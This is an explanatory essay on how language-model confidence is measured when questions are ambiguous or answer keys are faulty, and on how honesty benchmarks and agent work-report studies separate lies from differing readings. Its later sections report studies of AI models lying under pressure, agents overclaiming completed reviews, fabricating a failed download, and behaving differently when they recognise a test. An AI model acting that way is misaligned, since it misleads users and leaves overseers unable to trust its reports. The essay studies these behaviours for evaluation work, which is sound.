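The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows a model the question and its own answer, then requests "the probability that your guess is correct". The prompt doesn't specify whether "correct" means true or matching an answer key. Training can settle which meaning the model uses, even if nobody chose one. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule to teach models to state 67% when their chance of being correct is 66.7%, but a model trained this way learns its chance of matching the answer key used in training.

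Before a model answers a question, some researchers ask how confident it is that it will answer correctly. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) scores this confidence against the share of correct answers over many attempts. The model is then predicting its success rate on the question, not whether one particular answer is true.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the chance of producing those exact words is their product, about 0.68. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "granite" and "it is granite", therefore split the probability between them.

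*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods by reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in a stated confidence. If 8 and 9 are equally likely, the resulting confidence is 0.90, the average of their midpoints, 0.85 and 0.95.

Agreement methods generate several answers and group them by meaning. If seven out of ten answers are "granite", the agreement is 70%. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure only this internal consistency, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

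Researchers usually mark the model's answers against a key. They can then compute a Brier score, or check only whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A common measure for that check is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The scorer discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the accuracy of the rest. A PRR of 1 means all the wrong answers were discarded before any right ones, and a PRR of 0 means the order was no better than random. PRR doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

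### 95% sure, 57% likely to be marked right

Suppose a model answers "granite" to the rock question. It assigns a 95% probability to granite being right if the question is about the continents, and a 60% probability to the answer key using that reading. If granite is wrong on the other reading, the probability that the answer is marked right is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%.

The table gives the expected Brier score of an honest "95%" for each event it might refer to.

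| Event | Probability | Expected Brier score of "95%" |
|---|---|---|
| Granite is right for the continents | 95% | 0.05 |
| Granite matches a key with one reading | 57% | 0.39 |
| Granite matches a key that accepts the right answer on either reading | 95% | 0.05 |
| The model answers "granite" again, if it always picks the continents | 100% | 0.003 |
| The model answers "granite" again, if it picks the continents 60% of the time | 60% | 0.36 |

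If the answer key accepts only one reading of the question, the model's score is eight times as bad as on the event it was sure about, and worse than the 0.25 it would get for saying 50%. If half the questions in a test were like this one and the other half were clear, the answers the model gave with 95% confidence would be right 76% of the time. The model would look badly overconfident on a reliability diagram.

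Ambiguity can't explain some models' overconfidence, because their stated confidence hardly ever changes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Accepting any plausible answer

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models on AmbigQA, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and on a small set of yes/no questions from fact-checking sources. Their scoring accepts any answer in the answer key, so both yes and no count as correct for "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

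| Test | Model | Accuracy on unambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 49.7% |
| AmbigQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 75.9% | 67.5% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% | 79.9% |
| Yes/no | Qwen3-14B | 55.6% | 100% |
| Yes/no | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 100% |

All five models scored 100% on the ambiguous yes/no questions, since neither answer could be wrong. The overall scores imply that 82 of the 100 test questions were ambiguous. Llama got only 3 of the other 18 right, so its overall accuracy was 85%, below the 91% that flipping a coin would score on average.

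Language models scored lower on ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and TriviaQA, even though the answer keys accepted more answers for those questions. The researchers conclude that ambiguous questions are harder. The answer keys may also leave out some reasonable readings.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small network to predict which answers were wrong from measures of the model's uncertainty, then added information about whether the question was ambiguous. One version used the dataset's ambiguity labels and another used a classifier's estimate. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B, with separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning.

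| Uncertainty measures | Test | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| All six | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All six | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| All six | Yes/no | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.967 |

The jump to 0.967 comes from the answer key, which accepts both yes and no for some questions. Once the network identifies such a question, it can predict that the answer won't be marked wrong.

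The gains from semantic entropy need a different explanation, because in that case the estimates helped more than the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier also seems to pick up other signs of uncertainty, so it may add information that semantic entropy lacks. The gains nearly disappear when the network already has all six measures, which fits the second explanation.

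The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. Another language model wrote them, and the reported scores imply that it labeled nearly half of the questions ambiguous, but the paper gives the share as about 16%.

Still, ambiguity can make an error predictor less accurate. AmbigQA accepts both 256 and 21 as the number of levels in Pac-Man, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after 21. Using semantic entropy alone, the network predicted a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. That probability fell to almost zero when the ambiguity estimate was added, using a method that adjusts the error score directly.

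### Ignorance, several right answers and missing context

*Why Don't You Know?* separates the causes of uncertainty more cleanly. It uses 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked individually. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several acceptable answers. The third lacks a necessary detail, such as which region "that region" refers to, and the checkers made sure that no reading of it was clearly more likely than the others.

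The table gives PRRs. The last column mixes the single-answer questions with the ones that lack a detail.

| Method | Models | Single answer | Several right answers | Single answer and missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average of five | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | Average of five | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Stated percentage | Average of five | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
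| Stated percentage | GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Stated percentage | GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| Stated percentage | GPT-5.6 | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

Every method does worse once ignorance is not the only cause of uncertainty, but for opposite reasons. If a question has four equally good answers and the model knows them all, each may get a probability of 25%, which looks like guessing. If a detail is missing, the model tends to settle on one reading and repeat it, which looks like knowledge. (GPT-4.1's 0.855 is less solid than it seems, since the model got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong.)

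The five main models rarely asked for the missing detail. Llama-3.1-8B asked most often, on 19 of the 539 questions, and three models never asked. The researchers had not told the models to ask, but counted every direct answer to these questions as wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, by contrast, counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question in the yes/no set as right.

### Scoring against a distribution of answers

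An answer key can also give each acceptable answer a probability. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) assigned such probabilities to the answers to 468 questions with several right answers and 2,553 questions from AmbigQA. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so the key gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%.

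They then measured the model's ignorance as the gap between its own distribution and the key's. With p* for the key's probabilities and p for the model's, the gap is

Σ p* ln(p*/p).

Suppose the model assigns 50% to each of two answers. If the answer key does the same, the gap is zero, and the model's uncertainty comes entirely from the question's ambiguity. If the key assigns 100% to one answer, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model's output is the same either way, so no formula that uses only this output can separate ambiguity from ignorance. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

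Their experiments support this. For pairs of questions, they checked how often an uncertainty measure gave the higher score to the question with the larger gap, where 50% is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy did so 73–91% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 57–67% on the AmbigQA questions and 52–59% on those with several right answers. *MAQA* (2024) had also found that uncertainty measures degrade less on AmbigQA, and attributes this to most AmbigQA questions still calling for a single answer.

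Scoring against a distribution removes the penalty for spreading probability over several right answers, but it can penalise a model that gives only right answers. For example, a model that says Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1%, both of which are right, has a gap of about 0.9, the same as a model that gives the only right answer to a question a probability of 41%. Also, Wikipedia counts measure how often people write about a fact, which may differ from how often people asking the question have it in mind.

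### From words to meanings

Another problem with token probabilities is that they depend on wording. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that recommends "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, these become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total probability of recommending urgent action is still 0.60.

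Dixon lists the possible meanings in advance, adds up the probabilities of the phrases that express each one, and adjusts the totals using cases where the right probabilities are known. In one illustration, the adjustment turns a total of 0.60 for urgent language into a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent.

A model had to label each of 200 short market commentaries "risk-on", "mixed", "risk-off" or "unsure". Phrase probabilities matched the reference answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the percentages the model stated. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 12.6 points, so the advantage could be small. Phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score.

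A second experiment used simulated cases with known probabilities and two small OpenAI models. The correlation between the spread of probability over words and the true uncertainty was almost exactly zero before the adjustment and 0.74 afterwards. For new cases, ranges meant to contain the true probabilities 90% of the time did so 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other.

The result stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions added no information but reduced these figures to 71% and 81%.

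The method can identify phrases that mean the same thing, but someone has to list the meanings first. If the list for the rock question contained only "granite" and "basalt", the result would still not specify which part of the crust the probability was about.

### Faulty answer keys

Even when everyone reads the question the same way, the answer key may be wrong. Wrong answer keys can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, just as errors in a weather record can for a well-calibrated forecaster.

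Errors in well-known tests are common enough to affect models' scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of very hard academic questions. Across eight leading models, accuracy rose by an average of 7–10 percentage points overall, and by 30–40 points on items where the question or answer had been faulty. According to the paper, apparent calibration errors may come from such faults rather than from the models.

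*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looks for bad labels by examining which models get which items right. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that new tests copy labels from older ones, including the errors, so two tests may agree only because they share a mistake.

Faulty questions can change rankings as well as scores. *BenchMarker* (2026) removed badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice tests and found that some of the ten models it compared moved by up to two places in the ranking. Removing the same number of questions at random had a smaller effect.

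Correcting a test can introduce a new bias. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models helped choose 363 doubtful items from a test of word meanings, and reviewers changed 211 of them. If a panel flags items mainly where models disagree with the answer key, reviewers will find errors that lowered the models' scores but miss those that raised them, so the corrected scores will be somewhat too high.

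A model that reproduces an answer key's mistakes may have memorised the test, so both this paper and Land's use such matches to look for contamination.

### Asking, or stating the reading

If the person answers a clarifying question, the model in the rock example no longer has to guess what the person meant. Its chance of being right rises from 57% to 95%, provided it is as accurate about the ocean floor as about the continents.

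Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured the downside of asking clarifying questions. They turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading of a question. In each conversation, a simulated user with that reading in mind corrected the model's wrong assumptions and answered its relevant questions. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

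| Instructions | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Length in turns | Final accuracy | Conversations with no wrong assumptions or needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 59.8% | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 64.7% | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but doubled the length of the conversations and slightly lowered accuracy. The model often asked again about things the user had already settled. The tuned prompt, which the researchers wrote after reviewing such mistakes, gave the best balance. Real users may be less patient than the simulated user and less sure of what they meant.

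It is simpler for the model to state which reading its answer assumes. "Granite, if you mean the continents: 95%" makes clear which event the number refers to, and a scorer could mark it on that reading. None of these studies measured how this affects calibration, and some of their rules give no credit for it. *Why Don't You Know?* counts a reply that asks for the missing detail but also offers an answer as a plain answer, and so marks it wrong. Dutta and colleagues treat a reply that covers several readings as a series of separate assumptions. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite as finding that rewriting underspecified questions improves accuracy.

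### The reading most people intend

One objection is that a good model should know what people usually mean. Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, and someone who asks when the war ended doesn't want a list of wars. On this view, a model that answers the wrong reading has misunderstood the question, and it is fair to mark its answer wrong.

The objection is strong when one reading dominates. If 95% of people mean the continents and the answer key follows them, the model's chance of being marked right is at least 90%, so "95%" is only slightly too high. A test can also be unfair if it ignores how common each reading is. Dutta and colleagues gave every reading its own conversation, so a model that immediately answers using one reading can avoid a wrong assumption in only about 1,142 of 3,649 conversations (31%), even if it always picks the most common reading. GPT-5.4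 without instructions did so in 31.8%.

Knowing what people usually mean doesn't help much when the readings are closer to equally common. Even if a model correctly estimates that 60% of people mean the continents, it will still misread the other 40%. Dutta and colleagues found that models often fell back on the globally dominant reading, such as the American version of something rather than the British one, even when the user meant the other. They also acknowledge that deciding which readings are common involves some subjective judgment. An answer key may simply contain the reading its author thought of.

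The objection also doesn't justify reporting 95%. If readers will take the number as the probability that the model has correctly answered what the person wanted to know, the model should report 57%. But it would report the same number if the question's meaning were clear and its answer had only a 57% chance of being correct. In the first case the person should say which crust they mean, and in the second they should look the answer up. To know which to do, they need both the 95% and the 60%.

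## Honesty tests: a false statement or a different reading

Honesty tests look for cases in which a model says something it doesn't believe. A model that answers an ambiguous question wrongly may still have said what it believed. A tester who reads a statement differently from the model can easily confuse an honest mistake with a dishonest answer.

A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called this match consistency and contrasted it with quality, the match between the forecast and the weather. Suppose two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 40%, but it rains on 70% of days like this. The one who says 40% is honest but badly calibrated, while the one who says 70% to be on the safe side is dishonest, even though that forecast is perfectly calibrated.

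Most scores measure quality, meaning how well the forecast matches the observation, because the scorer doesn't have access to the forecaster's judgement. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to make forecasts consistent with their judgement, but it can't show whether they did. R
ainfall records therefore couldn't settle whether The Weather Channel's wet bias was deliberate.

A tester can ask the same language model a question many times in separate conversations, applying pressure to give a false answer in some of them and not in others.

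### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 test cases for *The MASK Benchmark*. Each case has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false about it, for instance while drafting a press statement. Most cases also include separate, neutral prompts about the same proposition.

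The researchers ask the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model reads each reply and records which answer the reply gives to the proposition, and a program compares the answers. A lie is a clear statement made under pressure that contradicts a clear belief. The test doesn't use the true poverty rate, so a model that is wrong about it can still be honest.

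Unclear cases don't count as lies. If a model gives conflicting answers to neutral prompts or can't answer them, the case counts as "no belief". If it avoids the question under pressure, the case counts as "evasive". The test also excludes matters of opinion, obvious fiction and prompts that present new evidence, because that evidence could change the model's belief.

But the unclear cases stay in the total, which affects the ranking. The last column of the table leaves them out.

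| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Unclear cases | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

The smallest model in the table, Llama 3.2 1B, had the lowest lie rate of any model tested, mainly because it rarely gave two clear answers to compare. When it did, it lied about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied twice as often as Llama overall, but was the most honest of these five models when it gave two clear answers.

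This also affects a main finding, that models trained with more computing power were less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation weakened but stayed negative when the researchers removed cases in which a model had no belief.

The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand to check the automatic marking, which agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. That is good enough to separate Grok 2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it may not be for newer models, which lie much less on this test. According to hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached an honesty rate of 95.4% in 2026, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the marking wrongly recorded a lie in 3% of cases, those errors would account for most of Mythos Preview's remaining 4.6%.

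### Whether the belief and the statement are about the same thing

MASK uses one written proposition for both the belief and the statement, which prevents most mismatches, but a model can still change its reading of the proposition under pressure. The benchmark gives the US poverty rate in 2020 as 11.4%, the official measure. The Census Bureau's supplemental measure was 9.1% that year. A model might say 11.4% every time it is asked neutrally, then choose 9.1% for a press statement that would benefit from a lower number. The comparison would record a lie, although each figure is correct for its own measure. Repeating the neutral question wouldn't reveal the switch, because the model changes measure only under pressure.

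One of MASK's six groups of cases has no belief question. Instead, the prompt supplies private facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. MASK treats those facts as the model's belief, which is reasonable only if the model accepts them.

The model and the tester can also disagree about whether a statement is a sincere claim. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a false statement as dishonest only if the situation requires honest communication. A model playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf may claim to be a villager, because the rules allow it. Drafting a press statement for someone else is harder to classify, since the model may treat the words as the client's. MASK counts such text as a lie because it could deceive readers.

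Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged them to cause little harm. If the model treats such an instruction as a request to play a role, the fault may lie in its judgement of when honesty is required, but a user who reads the false claim is misled either way.

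A model may also recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how this changed the model's behaviour. A model might lie more freely if it thinks nobody will read its press statement, or lie less if it thinks it is taking an honesty test.

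### Reports on completed work

AI agents now write code and review documents for hours, and their users often read only the final report. Testers can find false claims in that report by comparing it with a log of what the agent did, without asking the agent what it believes.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. The agents missed at least one file completely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, 52.8% of reports falsely claimed a complete review and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The researchers count both kinds as misleading, giving the headline figure of 80.4%.

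The benchmark counts a file as opened if the agent reads even one line that appears in no other file, so an agent can glance at a file and still get credit for it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. If those agents claimed to have read every file in full, their reports were also false, but the benchmark doesn't count them as false.

The rule can also be too strict. If an agent searches every file for passwords and one file contains none, the search returns no text from that file, so the file counts as unopened even though the agent could truthfully say "I searched every file." This shouldn't affect the 52.8%, because the judge was told to count only explicit claims to have read files in full. It matters more for the 27.5%, although those agents had still failed to explain their scope when asked.

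The false claims had practical consequences. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

None of this establishes that the agents lied, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent. An agent may have lost track of what it read, or it may have passed on a false report from a subagent, an agent to which it had delegated part of the work. When the researchers required delegation, Claude models opened every file more often, but when a review was incomplete, their report on it was more often misleading. Unchecked reports from subagents could explain some of that increase.

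Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 37% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the session log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported, so even a true claim could count. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt, but the assurance would have been unsupported even if the plugin had started.

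In a separate set of cases, users challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. The admission alone is weak evidence of a lie, because a model may agree with an annoyed user. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the claims with the logs, and left 56 of 395 unclassified because the logs were inconclusive. Of the other 339 claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the work often included real edits and passing tests.

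Some behaviour is much harder to explain as a mistake or a different reading. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. When a download failed, several models created a file themselves and presented it as the downloaded one.

Results vary greatly with the definition and the task. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries by Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40% of all runs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done; most of the 14 setups never did so in 12 runs. These figures can all be right, because leaving a file unread in a long review is a different event from faking a small repair.

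### "The tests pass"

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The agent fixes it, writes 12 tests for the fix, runs them and reports, "The tests pass." The grader then runs the program's full suite of 340 tests, including those 12, and three of the others fail.

An AI can say "the tests passed" in several different situations. The claimed event may be that the 12 new tests passed, while the defined event is that all 340 pass and the recorded event is the result on the grader's computer.

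| What the agent did and believed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran its 12 tests and meant only those | A different reading |
| Ran its 12 tests and thought they were the full suite | A mistake |
| Ran all 340, saw three fail and claimed that all had passed | A lie |
| Ran no tests but believed it had run them | A mistake |
| Ran no tests and knew it | A lie |
| Ran all 340, which passed, but the grader's computer has a newer software library | A different record |

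The log shows which tests the agent ran and their results. The user's request helps show what "the tests" should have meant. If the user had asked for the full suite, the agent's narrower reading was poor, though it could still be sincere. Rerunning the suite on the agent's setup would show whether the three failures come from the grader's computer.

The log can't show what the agent believed when it wrote the report. Xiao and colleagues discuss almost the same example. If the only evidence is a failed test and the words "All tests passed", they call the verdict inconclusive. They would call the report dishonest if the model had written in its reasoning, just before the report, that a test had failed. This assumes that the reasoning reflects the model's judgement, which isn't always safe. They cite a case in which a model described replying without any tools in its reasoning, then tried to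 upload data.

A tester can also ask the agent what it believes, but the wording of the question can make an honest report look like a lie or hide a real lie. Suppose the agent ran only its own 12 tests and suspects that others fail. If the tester asks, "Does the full suite pass?", the agent says no. A judge who takes "the tests pass" to mean the full suite then records a lie, although the agent was talking about its 12 tests. Suppose instead that the agent saw the full suite fail and is hiding it. If the tester asks, "Do the tests pass?", the agent can say yes again, and its belief seems to match its report. The tester should ask about the 12 tests and the 340 tests separately, and ask which of them the report was about.

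Suppose 100 agents report that the tests pass when the full suite fails. Of these, 70 meant only their own tests, 20 were mistaken, and 10 had seen the failures and hidden them. A grader who counts all 100 reports as lies gets a lying rate of 100% instead of 10%.

An agent might also think that the full suite has an 80% chance of passing and report that it passes. By Murphy's standard this report is inconsistent, as is a forecast of 100% from someone who believes 80%. Xiao and colleagues exclude differences in confidence from their definition, and MASK's comparison of clear answers would usually not detect them either.

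### Almost right, or merely early

One objection to this is that any agent caught in a false report can say it meant the other tests, and no one can prove otherwise.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that human experts make similar excuses. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost 20 years. They typically divided ten points of likelihood among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). When forecasts failed, many experts defended the thinking behind them. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three of these defences: the timing was off, the event almost happened, or the expert had bad luck.

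Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that the experts applied these arguments unevenly. They tended to reject the idea that history had almost gone another way when it challenged their view of the past, and to embrace it when it helped them defend a failed forecast. An expert who says "I was almost right" after a failure but never "I was almost wrong" after a success will look better than the record justifies.

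Tetlock nevertheless tested whether the defences would change his results. His "fuzzy-set" adjustments gave partial credit for outcomes that experts said had nearly happened or would still happen. The credit mainly helped the experts he called hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea and used these defences more. It narrowed their gap with the more accurate foxes, who draw on many ideas, but the gap closed only when the credit was very generous. Harsh scoring alone therefore does not explain the failures.

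Partial credit has a cost if forecasters know about it in advance. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that a government will fall this year, and it survives. The Brier score is 0.64. If the scorer accepts that it nearly fell and records the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the score improves to 0.25. Now let q be the expert's real probability and c the credit for a near miss, and suppose the expert can always get that credit when the government survives. The expected score for a forecast f is

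q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)(f − c)²,

which is lowest when f = q + (1 − q)c. With a real belief of 50% and a credit of 0.3, the best forecast is 65%. It has an expected score of 0.1225, while an honest 50% has 0.145. A rule meant to be fair to misunderstood forecasters would thus reward them for exaggerating.

If a grader accepts "I meant my own tests" after every failure, an agent could also learn that its best policy is to say "the tests pass" and explain later if necessary.

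### Fixing the reading before the result is known

Both problems shrink if the tester and the speaker agree on the reading before anyone knows the result. An expert who thinks a government will fall but isn't sure when can give one probability that it falls within a year and another that it falls within two. If it falls in 14 months, the second forecast gets full credit and the first gets none, and nobody has to argue about whether the expert was just early.

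The instructions could ask the coding agent for the command it ran, the number of tests and failures, and the version of the program. "12 run, 0 failed" is then true, and "340 run, 0 failed" is false if three failed. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that reports include the conditions of each check and list what remains unchecked. In their improved report on the plugin, they state that it started with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program still needs checking.

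Such instructions also change what the test measures. Real users often just ask an agent to fix something, and an agent that reports accurately on a form may still exaggerate in a casual summary. To test ordinary reports, the grader can leave the request unchanged and decide beforehand how to interpret common phrases. The grader could treat "all tests pass" as a claim about the full suite, and put "the tests pass" in a separate category unless the context makes its meaning clear.

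The judge should also decide what a report claims before seeing whether the claim is true. MASK does something close to this, since the judge extracts an answer from each reply and a program does the comparison. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the judge sees the list of unopened files while deciding what the agent claimed. Knowing that a file was unopened may make an ambiguous sentence look more like a claim to have read it. Marking a sample of reports without showing the judge the list would show how much this matters.

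Once the reading of the event is fixed, a tester can tell whether a statement about it is false, but still needs evidence of what the agent believed to call it a lie. It is safer to ask for that evidence before the agent learns the grader's result, because a later answer may be a new judgement or an excuse.

### Vague and technically true statements

Agreeing on the meaning of "the tests pass" doesn't help if the agent says "testing went well", because such a vague report is hard to prove dishonest. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes the same difficulty with political forecasts, where "might happen" is hard to prove wrong because it can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%.

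Some honesty scores reward evasion. MASK counts evasive replies as not lying, so a model could get a perfect score by never giving a clear answer under pressure. Xiao and colleagues exclude omissions and implied claims, which keeps their definition clear but leaves out many ways to mislead. Yang and colleagues propose giving graders three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it hides real progress. A good score should rate the accurate report above the other two.

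Technically true statements are even harder to judge. Suppose the agent sees three of the 340 tests fail and reports, "The 12 tests I wrote for this change pass." The agent believes this sentence, and it is true on any reading. Comparing the statement with the agent's beliefs would therefore reveal no lie, but many users would conclude that the program is ready.

A tester could show the report to several programmers who don't know about the failures and ask whether they would accept the work. If most would, the report is misleading. The log shows that the agent had seen the failures it left out, but the programmers' answers wouldn't show whether it meant to mislead or thought the three failures were unrelated to its repair.
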